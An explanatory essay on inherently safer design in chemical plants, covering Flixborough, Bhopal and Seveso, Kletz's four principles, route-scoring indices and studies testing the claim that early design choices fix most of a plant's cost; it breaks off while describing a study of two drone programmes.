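# Inherently safer design: why early choices matter most, and why industry was slow to adopt it

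## What inherently safer design means and how a chemical plant gets designed

In inherently safer design, engineers remove or reduce a hazard instead of adding equipment and procedures to control it. For example, a company that makes a toxic gas only as fast as it uses it has no storage tank to protect. The approach comes from the chemical industry. Trevor Kletz, a British chemist who advised Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) on safety, first set it out systematically in the late 1970s.

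### Flixborough and Kletz's lecture

On Saturday 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in eastern England. It killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. An official Court of Inquiry reported on the disaster in the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975). The works made caprolactam, the raw material of nylon 6. Nypro's first plant, which opened in 1967, started from phenol. When the company raised its capacity from 20,000 to 70,000 tons a year, it built a new section that started instead from cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, and blew air through it. The Court wrote that this "introduced a new dimension" to safety at the site.

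The cyclohexane ran through a chain of six reactors at 155°C, under enough pressure to keep it liquid far above its normal boiling point. Only about 6% of it reacted on each pass, so for every tonne of products leaving the last reactor, nearly 16 tonnes of unreacted cyclohexane had to be distilled and returned to the start. In March 1974 one reactor cracked. Staff removed it and bridged the gap with a bent pipe, drawn only in chalk on the workshop floor. Two months later the pipe failed. According to *Flixborough 50 Years On* (Turney, 2024), 10 to 15 tonnes of cyclohexane escaped, vaporised at once and soon reached a flame.

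The Court blamed the pipe and considered the original plant well designed and well built, though it also remarked that money spent on making a plant safer in the first place might often do more good than elaborate safety systems. Kletz pressed that last point much harder. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, he argued that the explosion was so large because the process was so inefficient. Its low conversion rate meant the plant had to hold a large inventory, the quantity of hazardous material present at one time. The two explanations are compatible, since the pipe caused the leak and the large inventory made the leak capable of flattening the works.

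Kletz made the general case in a lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He gave it in 1977, according to CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, though writers usually date it to 1978, when it was published. He complained that designers had never consciously thought about inventory: "we have accepted whatever inventory was called for by the design." He asked only that designers of new plants make a low inventory one of their aims. He did not want to ban plants with large inventories, because alternatives would take time to develop and might often prove impossible, and he was sure that good design and operation could keep large inventories under control. The industry was slow to adopt this aim, even after the toxic gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984, as Kletz later acknowledged in *Inherently Safer Plants*.

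### Hazard, risk and the four principles

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as the toxicity of chlorine or the energy in a cylinder of compressed air. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Hendershot (2004), a process safety engineer at the chemical company Rohm and Haas, points out in *Inherently Safer Design* that a hazard belongs to a material or the conditions of its use, so the only way to remove it is to change one or the other. A relief valve on a pressurised tank lowers the risk but doesn't remove the hazard, which is the pressure.

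Kletz called his original principles intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects. Engineers now mostly use four plainer verbs from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body. Hendershot gives plant examples of each:

- *Minimize*: use less of the hazardous material. A European company used phosgene, a highly toxic gas, to make fine chemicals, and stored many tons of it between the process that made it and the process that consumed it. It then developed a continuous process that makes phosgene on demand and feeds it straight to the consumer, with no storage in between.
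- *Substitute*: use a less hazardous material or reaction. For many years manufacturers made acrylate esters from acetylene and carbon monoxide, with toxic nickel carbonyl and corrosive hydrogen chloride also in the process. Most now start by oxidising propylene, which leaves them mainly with a fire hazard.
- *Moderate*: use the material in a less hazardous form or under milder conditions. One plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water. That cut the distance a dangerous cloud could drift after a leak by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather.
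- *Simplify*: take out complexity that invites mistakes. A maker of methyl acetate combined reaction and distillation in a single column, and so went from a reactor and nine columns to three columns in all. A large number of pipes, flanges and instruments went with them.

Sometimes the property that makes a product useful also makes it hazardous. Petrol has to burn to be useful, so no choice of chemistry can remove the fire hazard from a refinery. Its designers can still reduce the amount of petrol it holds at any one time and choose equipment that is less likely to leak.

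### Inherently safer, and merely safe

Kletz's followers like to use houses to explain the difference between safe and inherently safer design. Edwards (2004) writes in *Are We Too Risk-Averse for Inherent Safety?* that stairs are a major cause of serious accidents at home. A family can make them "safe" with good lighting, a handrail and a child gate, but a bungalow avoids the hazard because it has no stairs. This matters when something unforeseen goes wrong, such as a rotten tread that makes someone fall despite the lighting and handrail. Edwards thinks most chemical plants are safe enough. Calling one plant inherently safer than another means that its safety depends less on added parts that have to keep working.

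Engineers sort safeguards into four kinds, which Hendershot ranks by how reliable they usually are. Inherent measures come first, followed by passive measures, which leave the hazard in place but work without sensing anything or moving. For example, a reactor vessel that can withstand 200 pounds per square inch will contain a runaway reaction that reaches 120. Active measures come third. They have to detect a problem and respond to it, like a switch that stops the pump when a tank is nearly full. Procedural measures come last because they depend on people, such as an operator who has to remember to shut off the feed and cool the reactor when the temperature passes 75°C.

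The ranking has exceptions, and its categories can overlap. One could call that strong reactor vessel inherent or passive, and Hendershot, who also wrote the CEP article, doubts that the label matters if the design is good. Kletz, who was stricter, wrote that fire insulation is passive but can fall off, or maintenance crews can forget to put it back, whereas a material that does not burn needs no insulation.

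Alarms, relief valves, barriers and procedures make up a plant's added-on protection. In a risk assessment, each safeguard counts as a protection layer, which lowers the frequency of an accident by some factor. Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years without a cut-off switch, and the switch fails one time in a hundred. With the switch, the analyst expects an overflow once in a thousand years. The switch does not change how much spills when the tank does overflow. Nearly every plant needs several layers, because no design removes every hazard.

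### Safer with respect to a stated hazard

A process has many hazards, and a change that reduces one can increase another. Hendershot therefore insists that a design is inherently safer only in the context of a particular hazard. His best example is refrigeration. Early refrigerators used ammonia (toxic and flammable), light hydrocarbons (flammable) or sulphur dioxide (toxic and corrosive). In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do away with those dangers. Decades later scientists found that CFCs damage the ozone layer, a hazard no one had considered, and governments began to phase them out. Some makers of home refrigerators have since gone back to a flammable hydrocarbon, isobutane, but in quantities as small as 120 grams.

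The answer can also depend on who is exposed. The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center's *Challenges in Implementing Inherent Safety Principles in New and Existing Chemical Processes* (2002) describes a plant that can get its chlorine from either one-ton cylinders or a 90-ton rail car. The rail car is inherently safer for the operator, who would otherwise have to connect and disconnect cylinders several times a day, but the cylinders are inherently safer for a neighbour several miles away, because no single cylinder holds enough chlorine to reach him. Location can matter too, since the bungalow loses its advantage on land that often floods.

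The concept is still meaningful, but a reader learns little from the phrase "inherently safer" unless the writer names the hazard, and sometimes also who is at risk.

### From product to running plant

Chemical projects follow a fairly regular series of steps. Mansfield and Cassidy described the early ones in *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design*, as part of a project for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator. Flixborough provides examples for most of them.

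Business planners and marketing staff first decide what the company will sell, for example an insect killer or a repellent, or a solvent-based or water-based paint. Chemists then choose the route, the series of reactions that turns raw materials into the product. Edwards says they mostly want a working route as soon as possible and expect the engineers to deal with the safety and efficiency of production later. At Nypro, the product was caprolactam, and the move from phenol to cyclohexane was a choice of route.

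The next step is the flowsheet, which sets out each reaction stage and its conditions. Chemists often develop it alongside trials in a small pilot plant. A flowsheet specifies things like the temperature and pressure in Nypro's reactors.

In concept design, process engineers take over from the chemists. They turn the flowsheet into industrial-scale operations, calculate the flows of material and energy, decide whether the plant will run continuously or in batches, and select the main equipment, such as Flixborough's six reactors in a row. The concept stage covers all the work up to this point, before detailed drawings exist, and ends with the concept freeze, the review after which the company treats the basic concept as settled. Managers appraise the project at every step until they approve construction. According to Edwards, the early appraisals mainly consider whether the company can make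 the product, whether it can afford the plant and whether the return will be adequate.

Detailed design needs many more people. Piping, mechanical, control and civil engineers specify the vessels, pipes and instruments and decide where everything goes. At Flixborough, the layout put the control room very close to the reactors. According to CEP (2013), the director of a large project has overall responsibility for safety, and a safety manager does the daily work.

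Detailed design also produces the drawings needed for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team works through the piping and instrument diagrams section by section, using prompts such as "no flow" or "more pressure" to ask what could cause each deviation, what harm would follow and whether the safeguards are adequate. Flavell-While reports that the method began at ICI, where production manager Ken Gee spent three days a week for four months examining the design of a new phenol plant this way.

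A HAZOP is thorough, but it often came too late to change the process. ICI's *Is There a Simpler Solution?*, a safety newsletter from November 1978, describes the company's usual practice as designing a plant, identifying the hazards and then adding protective equipment. Companies order pressure vessels early in a project, for example, so a team that later finds it needs stronger ones has to rely on relief valves and a flare instead. A study could still lead to some changes. One plant's design had a titanium blower for chlorine gas, and because titanium reacts rapidly with dry chlorine, the designers had added an elaborate system of trips to keep the gas wet. After a study of the design, the company chose an old-fashioned blower of rubber-covered steel, which made the trip system much simpler.

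Earlier and coarser reviews exist. In about 1970, ICI developed a series of six hazard studies, each tied to a phase of the project. IChemE, the British institution for chemical engineers, describes a "study 0" on inherent safety that was later added to the front of the series. In the version that the engineering company ABB sells, described in its *Oil & Gas and Chemicals*, the first study takes place at the start of process development, the second uses preliminary flow diagrams, and the third is HAZOP.

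Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) is the numerical counterpart of these reviews. Analysts calculate how often each accident would happen and how much harm it would do, then compare the result with a target. A full calculation needs equipment sizes, inventories and a layout, so companies normally do it after choosing a concept. A rougher one can be done earlier. The *Guidelines for Integrating Process Safety into Engineering Projects* place both a preliminary inherently safer design review and a "concept risk analysis" before the company selects its option.

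In Britain, companies must usually cut risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that a further cut would cost grossly more than it is worth. For offshore oil and gas installations, HSE's *Design management* tells inspectors that meeting this test depends significantly on efforts to make the design inherently safer in the earliest stages of a project.

Contractors then build and test the plant. The operating company's managers and operators run it, often for decades, and keep modifying it. The bypass pipe at Flixborough was one such modification, and the people who approved it thought it was a routine plumbing job. The US Chemical Safety Board's later bulletin, *Management of Change*, calls for a systematic review of the safety effects of every such change, planned or improvised.

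Engineers can also make an existing plant inherently safer through safety changes called retrofits. Kletz noted that after Bhopal many companies drastically cut their stocks of toxic intermediates without rebuilding anything. Changing the process itself is harder. In the Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center's example of the house with stairs, the owners could turn it into a bungalow only at enormous expense, but they could put in lower, deeper steps and more landings so that people wouldn't fall as far.

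## The engineering argument that early choices matter most

Advocates of inherently safer design argue that avoiding hazards in a chemical plant adds little cost if designers do it early enough. Similarly, the owners of a house with stairs could have had a bungalow at little extra cost if they had asked for one before the architect started drawing. A plant's major hazards come from its materials, its chemistry and the quantities it holds, and the choice of process route and concept settles most of these. Later decisions build on that choice, so by detailed design engineers can mostly only control the hazards that remain. Some steps of this argument are stronger than others.

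### From materials to added-on protection

Specialists broadly agree about where major hazards come from. For *Quantifying Inherent Safety of Chemical Process Routes*, a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, Lawrence (1996) asked a panel of them how much each property of a process matters to its inherent safety. Seven people gave scores from one to five. Inventory received the maximum 35 points, toxicity 34 and chemical stability 30, followed by temperature, pressure and flammability. These scores are only the opinions of people with a strong interest in the approach, but they fit the physics, since a plant can't release more poison than it holds or makes. Hazards don't account for all of the harm, though. At Flixborough, much of it came from the position of the control room, a matter for detailed design.

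The chemical route determines which materials a plant has to handle. For example, manufacturers can make acrylonitrile, an ingredient of plastics and fibres, from acetylene and hydrogen cyanide, both very hazardous. They can also make it from propylene and ammonia. This route produces hydrogen cyanide only as a minor by-product, so the plant doesn't need a supply of it.

The quantity of hazardous material in a process depends largely on the design concept. Until the 1950s, manufacturers made nitroglycerine in one-tonne batches while an operator watched the temperature for signs of a runaway reaction, sitting on a one-legged stool so that he couldn't fall asleep. The reaction is very fast, and mixing took up most of the time. A later design used the same chemistry but mixed the ingredients in a small continuous reactor, which cut their time in the reactor from 120 minutes to 2 and its contents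 from 1,000 kilograms to 1.

Later decisions depend on earlier ones. Engineers size pumps, pipes and relief valves for particular materials at particular flows and pressures, so a change to the process can undo a lot of work. Lawrence estimates that a change may take an hour or two while the process exists only in flowsheet software, but days, weeks or months once engineers are designing individual equipment. According to Mansfield and Cassidy, a company may have committed up to 80% of a plant's cost by the time it has a conceptual flowsheet.

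Edwards quotes a 2003 letter by Stanley Grossel, who had worked in the process industries since 1950. Grossel would receive a finished process, tell his managers that it was hazardous and ask them to modify it. They would answer that it was too late, because they had already spent too much time and money, and that he should add as much safety equipment as necessary. A company willing to pay could still have reworked the chemistry, so "too late" in this argument usually means "too expensive".

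Edwards concludes that a company can avoid a major hazard only by fundamentally changing the product, raw materials, chemistry or production process. Engineers often illustrate the argument that early choices matter most with a curve that falls steadily from concept to operation. Lawrence includes one, and Heikkilä (1999), in *Inherent safety in process plant design*, reproduces Kletz's. Both curves are sketches that are not based on measurements, so they add no evidence for the argument.

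### What designers can still change at each stage

Mansfield and Cassidy tried to turn the argument into a working method by dividing the early part of a project into four stages and proposing a way to challenge the plan at each one. When the company specifies the product, its sales staff, chemists and designers meet to ask whether another product, such as granules instead of an aerosol, would meet the same need. During route selection, chemists look for other starting materials, solvents and types of reaction, and compare the hazards of every material and intermediate.

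Once there is a chemical flowsheet, a team reviews it using two lists of prompts, one about materials and one about conditions such as temperature, concentration and mixing. The team rates each alternative as better than, equal to or worse than the original. In concept design, engineers break the process into basic operations and ask what each one is for and whether something else could do the job. Mansfield and Cassidy warn that it is very easy at this point to copy the last plant, or to include equipment without asking whether the process needs it.

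The four principles have different amounts of room at each stage:

| Stage | Choices still open | Room for the four principles |
|---|---|---|
| Product specification | What to sell and in what form | All four, since a different product can avoid the process altogether |
| Route selection | Raw materials, intermediates, reactions | Substitute has the most room; a route with fewer steps is simpler |
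| Chemical flowsheet | Solvents, catalysts, temperature, pressure, concentration | Moderate has the most room; better conversion also helps to minimize |
| Concept design | Batch or continuous, main equipment, storage between steps | Minimize and simplify |
| Detailed design | Pipe materials, vessel strength, layout, controls | Simplify, and local uses of the others |
| Operation | Stocks, deliveries, some operating conditions | Minimize stocks; sometimes moderate |

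The principles can conflict within a stage. In making vinyl acetate, for example, a designer can accept a higher pressure in return for a smaller inventory. One process reacts ethylene, acetic acid and oxygen as a vapour at atmospheric pressure, but only 10 to 15% reacts on each pass, so the plant has to store a lot of corrosive acetic acid and recover what is left over. Another version runs in the liquid phase at 30 atmospheres and converts 95 to 98%. It also produces acetaldehyde, which the plant can turn into acetic acid, so there is no need to keep a stock of the acid.

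Mansfield and Cassidy expect many safety improvements in detailed design too, especially in making the plant easier to operate and maintain, but they doubt that these will change its basic risks as dramatically. *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, by Ellis, gives an example that supports their view. When high-pressure crude oil passes through a control valve, the drop in pressure can chill the pipe until it becomes brittle. Designers usually add a temperature sensor that shuts off the flow, but Ellis would specify a steel that can withstand the lowest credible temperature. His design doesn't depend on a sensor that could fail, but the pipe still contains the same oil at the same pressure.

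A HAZOP team could also propose more far-reaching late changes, such as a more active catalyst or better mixing, either of which might let the reaction run at a lower temperature or pressure (Yang, 2018, *Incorporation of inherently safer design principles in process safety assurance*).

The 1976 accident at Seveso, Italy, is harder to reconcile with the argument that early choices matter most. A runaway reaction spread dioxin, a highly toxic compound, over the surrounding area. The reaction ran at 158°C and could run away at temperatures as low as 185°C. The plant normally heated the reactor with steam at 190°C, but that day the steam had reached 300°C because demand for it was low. Lawrence notes that steam below 185°C could not have set off the runaway. The company could have chosen cooler steam long after it had settled the chemistry, and that choice would have removed this cause of a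 major accident without any alarm or valve.

The argument is therefore strongest for substitution, because the opportunity to replace a main ingredient or intermediate largely disappears once a company commits to a route. Opportunities to minimize and moderate last longer.

### Bhopal: the route and the storage tank

The standard example of an early choice is the plant at Bhopal, which made the insecticide carbaryl in two steps. Methylamine and phosgene reacted to give methyl isocyanate and hydrogen chloride. The methyl isocyanate then reacted with alpha-naphthol to give carbaryl. The plant stored about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate between the two steps. Lawrence writes that 25 tonnes escaped in 1984, while Edwards writes that all 40 did. Estimates of the immediate deaths range from 2,000 to 8,000, and Edwards adds that many thousands more people have died since.

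A manufacturer can make carbaryl by combining the same three raw materials in a different order. Alpha-naphthol first reacts with phosgene to give a chloroformate and hydrogen chloride. The chloroformate then reacts with methylamine to give carbaryl and more hydrogen chloride. This route doesn't produce methyl isocyanate, so there is none to leak.

This second route is inherently safer with respect to methyl isocyanate, but it still needs phosgene and methylamine and gives off just as much hydrogen chloride. Its designers would also have to assess the chloroformate. Lawrence thinks engineers should still regard the route as inherently unsafe because it uses phosgene.

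The choice of route was only one of two decisions that mattered. The other was to store methyl isocyanate, an intermediate that the plant made in one step and used up in the next. Edwards argues that the company should not have stored it at all, and certainly not 40 tonnes of it. The company could have decided against storage during detailed design or while the plant was running. Ellis reports that after the accident the operating company, Union Carbide, decided to reduce and eliminate the storage of toxic intermediates at similar plants around the world. But a plant in West Virginia still held methyl isocyanate more than twenty years later.

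Bhopal only partly supports the case for early choices, although it is the standard example. To remove methyl isocyanate from the process, the company would have had to choose the other route at the start or pay to rebuild later, but it could have reduced the amount on site at almost any time.

### Scoring routes before a plant exists

A chemist can see the difference between the carbaryl routes on paper. But often each route has its own mixture of hazards, and a company needs some way to compare them. In 1993 Edwards and Lawrence published the Prototype Index of Inherent Safety, which scores a route using only what chemists know when they choose it. Lawrence's thesis sets out the calculation, which treats each reaction step separately.

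The process score adds points for a step's temperature, pressure and yield (the share of the raw material that becomes product). A step at room temperature gets 0 for temperature, for example, and one at 900°C or more gets 10. A yield of 100% gets 0, and each ten percentage points lost adds about one point.

Each chemical in the step gets points for inventory, toxicity, flammability and explosiveness, and the highest total becomes the step's chemical score. The two scores together make the step score, and the step scores add up to the route's index. A higher index means a less safe route.

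Lawrence tried the index on six routes to methyl methacrylate, the raw material of acrylic glass. The conventional route begins by making hydrogen cyanide from methane, ammonia and oxygen. That step runs at 1,200°C (10 points) and low pressure (1 point) with a yield of 64% (4 points), so its process score is 15. Hydrogen cyanide, the worst chemical present, gets 1 point for inventory and 4 each for toxicity, flammability and explosiveness. Those 13 points bring the step's score to 28. Five more steps, including one that reacts the hydrogen cyanide with acetone to make acetone cyanohydrin, bring the route's total to 103.

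| Route to methyl methacrylate | Steps | Chemical score | Process score | Index | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetone cyanohydrin | 6 | 58 | 45 | 103 | 17.2 |
| Ethylene, through propionaldehyde | 4 | 49 | 30 | 79 | 19.8 |
| Propylene | 4 | 39 | 28 | 67 | 16.8 |
| Ethylene, through methyl propionate | 3 | 35 | 17 | 52 | 17.3 |
| Isobutylene | 3 | 24 | 25 | 49 | 16.3 |
| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 3 | 25 | 22 | 47 | 15.7 |

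The order is believable, since the worst route uses hydrogen cyanide, the next three use carbon monoxide, and the two safest are almost the same process. To test the order, Lawrence asked eight specialists, including Kletz, to rank the routes by gut feeling in no more than two hours. Their combined ranking was close to the index's, with a rank correlation (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) between 0.83 and 0.94, depending on the size of accident he asked them to consider. The main difference was that the panel thought the propylene route, which uses hydrogen fluoride, was about as bad as the hydrogen cyanide route.

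Lawrence then gave the panel the individual steps in random order, asked for a score from one to five for each, and added up the scores for each route. These totals agreed with the index slightly better, but most of the agreement came from the number of steps. When he divided both sets of totals by the number of steps, the correlation fell to between 0.43 and 0.60, which could easily be chance with only six routes. By the index's average score per step, the acetone cyanohydrin route was only third worst, after the two ethylene routes. The index and the specialists often disagreed about individual steps.

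Counting steps is reasonable because more steps mean more pipework and more places for leaks, but several of the specialists doubted that a route with two steps is necessarily twice as bad as a route with one. The specialists were also not a fully independent check. Five of the eight had posts at Loughborough, and two said they had marked the acetone cyanohydrin route more leniently because they had worked on such plants.

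Lawrence later built a second index, which estimates possible deaths and covers storage and separation as well as reactions. For fires and explosions, it converts the material into an equivalent mass of TNT, Q tonnes, and estimates deaths as 0.85 × Q^(2/3), where 0.85 is the local population density in thousands per square kilometre. Two weeks' supply of acetone for the conventional route, about 1,220 tonnes, is equivalent to 404 tonnes of TNT, which gives an estimate of about 47 possible deaths.

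The acetone cyanohydrin route was still the worst, with 180 possible deaths, and the tertiary butyl alcohol route was still the best, with 62, but the methyl propionate route dropped from third safest to fifth. Storage accounted for more than four-fifths of the possible deaths on every route. This complicates the case for early choices in the same way Bhopal does, because the route determines what a plant needs to store, but managers can change the size of the stock later. By Lawrence's formula, halving a stock would cut the possible deaths from an explosion by about 37%.

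Heikkilä criticised the 1993 index for concentrating on reactions, when most of a plant's equipment doesn't carry them out. Her index adds heat of reaction, corrosion, dangerous interactions between chemicals, the type of equipment and the structure of the process. She scores the structure by comparing it with a database of good and bad designs that includes past accidents. In *Development of an inherent system safety index (ISSI)*, Sultana and Haugen measure how far each property of a process departs from a harmless condition. They also find the tertiary butyl alcohol route safest.

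In *Inherent EHS Considerations in Process Development*, Hassim, Grönlund and Hurme compared twelve indices of safety, health and environmental effects, again on routes to methyl methacrylate. Safety scores correlated fairly well with both health and environmental scores (R² = 0.78). Agreement among indices is weaker evidence when researchers keep testing them on the same product. Lawrence thought these routes might have made the specialists' task easy, because most had obvious dangers.

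### What the weights do to a ranking

An index has to add unlike things together, which Lawrence's thesis calls the "apples and pears" problem. The 1993 index gives a score of 10 to both a temperature of 900°C and a yield below 10%, though no physical law makes them equally bad. If a company gave process conditions twice the weight they have in that index, the methyl propionate route would score 69, tying with tertiary butyl alcohol as the safest of the six. The three worst routes would stay in the same order.

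The scales also contain hidden weights. Any inventory up to 250 tonnes scores 1 point. The reactors in Lawrence's examples hold only a few tonnes of each chemical, so inventory hardly affects the index, although his panel considered it the most important property. The explosiveness score depends on the width of the range of concentrations in air at which a gas can explode. One specialist pointed out that this makes ammonia look worse than ethane, although ethane can ignite at a much lower concentration. Hydrogen cyanide's exposure limit, 10 parts per million, lies on the boundary between two toxicity bands, and Lawrence gives it 3 points in a worked example but 4 in his results.

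Heikkilä reports that Hendershot objects to overall indices because each contains its developer's judgement about which hazards matter most. Users have to accept that judgement or substitute their own, and if they substitute their own, they can't compare their results with anyone else's. Hendershot would rather assess each hazard with an established index and weigh the results openly. Heikkilä replies that the established indices contain judgements too.

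Yang proposes calculating physical effects instead, such as the distance at which a fire's heat would still kill. If that distance is 20 metres and the company is concerned about everything within 100 metres, Yang multiplies the most severe damage level, 10, by 20/100 to get 2. The result has a clearer meaning than points for temperature. But to choose between designs, Yang gives equal weight to risk reduction and practicability, and that weighting is another judgement.

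An index is therefore more useful for identifying a clearly bad route than for choosing between routes with similar scores. A route that scores 103 would probably still come out worse than one that scores 47 under any reasonable change of weights, but the differences between 47, 49 and 52 mean very little.

### Knowing least when freest to choose

The strongest objection to the argument is that designers have the most freedom when they know the least. According to Heikkilä, engineers at the preliminary stage know the raw materials, products and by-products, the rough capacity, the main parts of the process and an approximate range of temperatures and pressures. They don't yet have the piping diagrams needed for a full HAZOP or the site plan needed for Dow Chemical's widely used fire and explosion index. An early choice could replace a familiar hazard with one that nobody has found yet, as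 happened when refrigerator makers adopted CFCs.

In Lawrence's index, missing data can change which route ranks as safer. When he didn't know how long material would stay in a reactor, he assumed an hour. Six of his eight specialists said they needed information about inventory or throughput. Where he had no data, the index added no points, which made a route look safer. One step of the methyl propionate route has no process score at all. Methacrolein, the worst chemical in two steps of the isobutylene route, has no score for explosiveness. If it had scored 2, like acetone, the isobutylene route's total would have risen from 49 to 53, and it would have ranked as less safe than the methyl propionate route.

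Choosing between routes requires much less information than predicting accidents. Designers can see without an equipment list that one way of making carbaryl involves methyl isocyanate and the other does not. Similarly, Lawrence says that a rough estimate of inventory, rather than a calculation to the nearest kilogram, is enough for a guide to the safest route.

Waiting for more information doesn't solve the problem either. As a project advances, engineers learn a lot about the route they are developing but almost nothing about the ones they rejected. If they come to regret the choice, they would have to start on an alternative knowing about as little as they did the first time.

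Companies can also gather some of the knowledge earlier. Heikkilä lists laboratory tests for toxicity, instability and explosive reactions among the work that can come before preliminary design. Lawrence suggests comparing the inherent safety of several routes between the first and second of ICI's hazard studies, before engineers develop a flowsheet. The INSIDE Project's *The INSET Toolkit* (1997) similarly has companies screen and rank the possible chemical routes and eliminate the unfavourable ones in its first stage, then evaluate routes in more detail in its second. A company can then keep two close candidates until it has better data, though it has to pay to develop both.

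Cost limits how far companies can take this. Edwards points out that they consider many ideas, take only a few to production, and give each one few resources at the start. Mansfield and Cassidy suggest appointing someone on the team to think about the "plant after next". If the company rejects an idea because the current design has gone too far, it could then consider that idea when it next chooses a route.

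## Design records that test how much early decisions fix

Engineers who argue for early safety work often cite a number. Mansfield and Cassidy, for example, say that early choices commit up to 80% of a plant's cost. Writers on product design give figures from 70% to 90%. Several researchers have looked for the evidence behind these figures or collected new evidence from products, project files and accident reports.

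People who quote the number tend to run together three quantities:

- *Committed cost*: the share of the final cost that earlier choices have already settled.
- *Cost of change*: what a company has to pay, in rework, delay or new equipment, to reverse a choice later.
- *Remaining hazard reduction*: how much of a hazard designers could still remove at a given point in the project.

Inherently safer design depends on how much a hazard can still be reduced, and committed cost and cost of change are only indirect evidence of that. At Seveso, the company could still have switched to cooler steam after paying for its plant, so a high committed cost did not rule out a useful change. Nor does a low committed cost mean that a hazard can be removed, since a refinery's designers can't eliminate the fire hazard of petrol even before any money is committed.

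### Where the 80% came from

Mansfield and Cassidy took their figure from the notes of a one-day symposium their project ran in 1992. They give no data for it, and later in the paper they write that companies would want "some hard evidence" before accepting that inherently safer plants save money. In *Life cycle costing*, written for the brewing industry, Cluett writes that 70% of the cost of ownership is fixed at the concept phase and another 20% during engineering design and construction, which leaves 10% for the owner to influence afterwards.

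These percentages are shares of different costs. Cluett means everything an owner spends over the life of an asset, Mansfield and Cassidy mean the cost of a plant, and product designers usually mean the cost of making one unit. There is no obvious reason why the percentage should be 70 or 80% for all three.

In *Does Product Design Really Determine 80% of Manufacturing Cost?*, Ulrich and Pearson (1993) looked for the original studies behind the 80% figure, which they admitted to having cited many times themselves. A table in a widely used engineering textbook put the influence of design at 70% of manufacturing cost. The table came from a magazine article that drew on an internal study at Ford. When Ulrich and Pearson tracked the study down, a Ford employee told them it was "just an informal survey, I wouldn't base too much on it."

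Another reference led to Rolls-Royce, where engineers had reviewed 2,000 drawings of parts and concluded that 80% of the opportunities to cut costs would require changing a part's design. This finding concerns savings the engineers thought they could still make, which are close to the opposite of costs already fixed. It also concerns individual parts, whose design in a chemical plant would be part of detailed design.

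Ulrich and Pearson thought the claim had logical problems too. On one common reading, the lowest possible cost of manufacturing a given design is 80% of the highest. But there is no highest possible cost, because a bad enough factory could scrap 99 of every 100 mouldings.

Their other objection, which matters more for safety, is that a design can commit a firm to costs the designers can't control. If an electrical component must contain a certain amount of gold for physical reasons, its design fixes most of the cost, but the firm might save more by trading gold well than by improving the design. In the same way, a chemical concept can settle most of a plant's hazard even if no safer concept was available. A high committed share therefore justifies early effort only if the designers had a real alternative.

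### Eighteen coffee makers

Ulrich and Pearson defined two measurable ranges of unit cost. The *design range* is the difference between the most expensive and the cheapest design when the same factory makes all of them. The *manufacturing range* is the difference between the most expensive and the cheapest factory when all of them make the same design. If the design range is much larger, the firm should concentrate on design, although it also has to consider what each improvement would cost.

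Ulrich and Pearson then took apart 18 automatic drip coffee makers, all of which brewed in the same way and, according to *Consumer Reports*, made equally good coffee. They counted the parts and fasteners, estimated how long each machine would take to assemble and asked suppliers to quote prices for the components a manufacturer would buy in. They put these figures into a cost model with six imaginary factories, one well run and one poorly run in each of a low-cost, medium-cost and high-cost economy. They based the difference between good and bad management on their own experience of more than a dozen similar plants.

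Their estimates for the costliest design, a Krups, and the cheapest, a Rowenta, show how the two ranges work:

| Factory | Krups 178 | Rowenta FG22-0 | Difference between designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-cost economy, poorly run | $14.54 | $9.72 | $4.82 |
| Low-cost economy, well run | $8.06 | $4.98 | $3.08 |
| Difference between factories | $6.48 | $4.74 | |

Over the whole sample, design differences accounted for slightly less of the variation in cost than manufacturing differences did. The result depends heavily on which factories a firm could realistically use. Ulrich and Pearson considered a firm that already had a well-run plant in a high-cost economy and a poorly run one in a low-cost economy, and could improve the second. For that firm, they put the manufacturing range at 31% of average cost and the design range at 48%.

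The table also shows why "the share of cost that design determines" has no single value. The Rowenta's design saves $4.82 in the expensive factory but only $3.08 in the cheap one. A design's cost depends on later decisions about where to make it, whom to buy from and how to run the plant, so a company can't work out how much a design has committed it to spending without making assumptions about those decisions.

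The journal version, Ulrich and Pearson's *Assessing the Importance of Design Through Product Archaeology* (1998), puts more weight on design. It estimates what each machine would cost to make in the same hypothetical factory and finds a spread of about 50% of the average manufacturing cost. Differences in skill among the development teams seemed the most plausible explanation. A spread that wide in a simple household appliance is good evidence that design matters, though it doesn't mean that design fixes 80% of the cost.

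Neither version tests the concept stage. Ulrich and Pearson deliberately left out radical departures from existing designs, and Ulrich pointed out in Wharton Magazine's *The Inside Story of Product Design* that the study takes the basic technology as given. He expected larger differences if the technology could also vary. An equivalent study in the chemical industry would compare 18 plants that all use the same route.

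Some of the differences they did find came from small choices. Braun made its water tank from polypropylene, which costs half as much as the alternatives but tends to show unsightly marks where surfaces meet. Its designers hid the marks with a ribbed pattern. Designers can make a choice like that long after they have decided how the machine will brew coffee.

### Two drone programmes

The 80% figure remained in use after this criticism. *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development* (Tan, Otto and Wood, 2017) wrongly cites the coffee-maker research as confirming it. But the paper also uses a record of when a company made its design mistakes and how much work it took to correct them, which Ulrich and Pearson did not have.

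The company was a large aerospace firm that had developed two unmanned aircraft over seven years. *A Comparison of Design Decisions Made Early and Late in Development* (Tan, Otto and Wood, 2017), a conference version of the study, puts the effort at 275 person-years. The researchers went through 264 change requests, failure reports and review documents, which covered 211 requirements. They found 58 defects, meaning poor decisions that made the aircraft miss a requirement. In one case, an electronics module reached 55°C in a test although its limit was 50°C. The engineers proposed moving an air scoop to improve the cooling, and the researchers traced the mistake to an inadequate analysis of the heat load.

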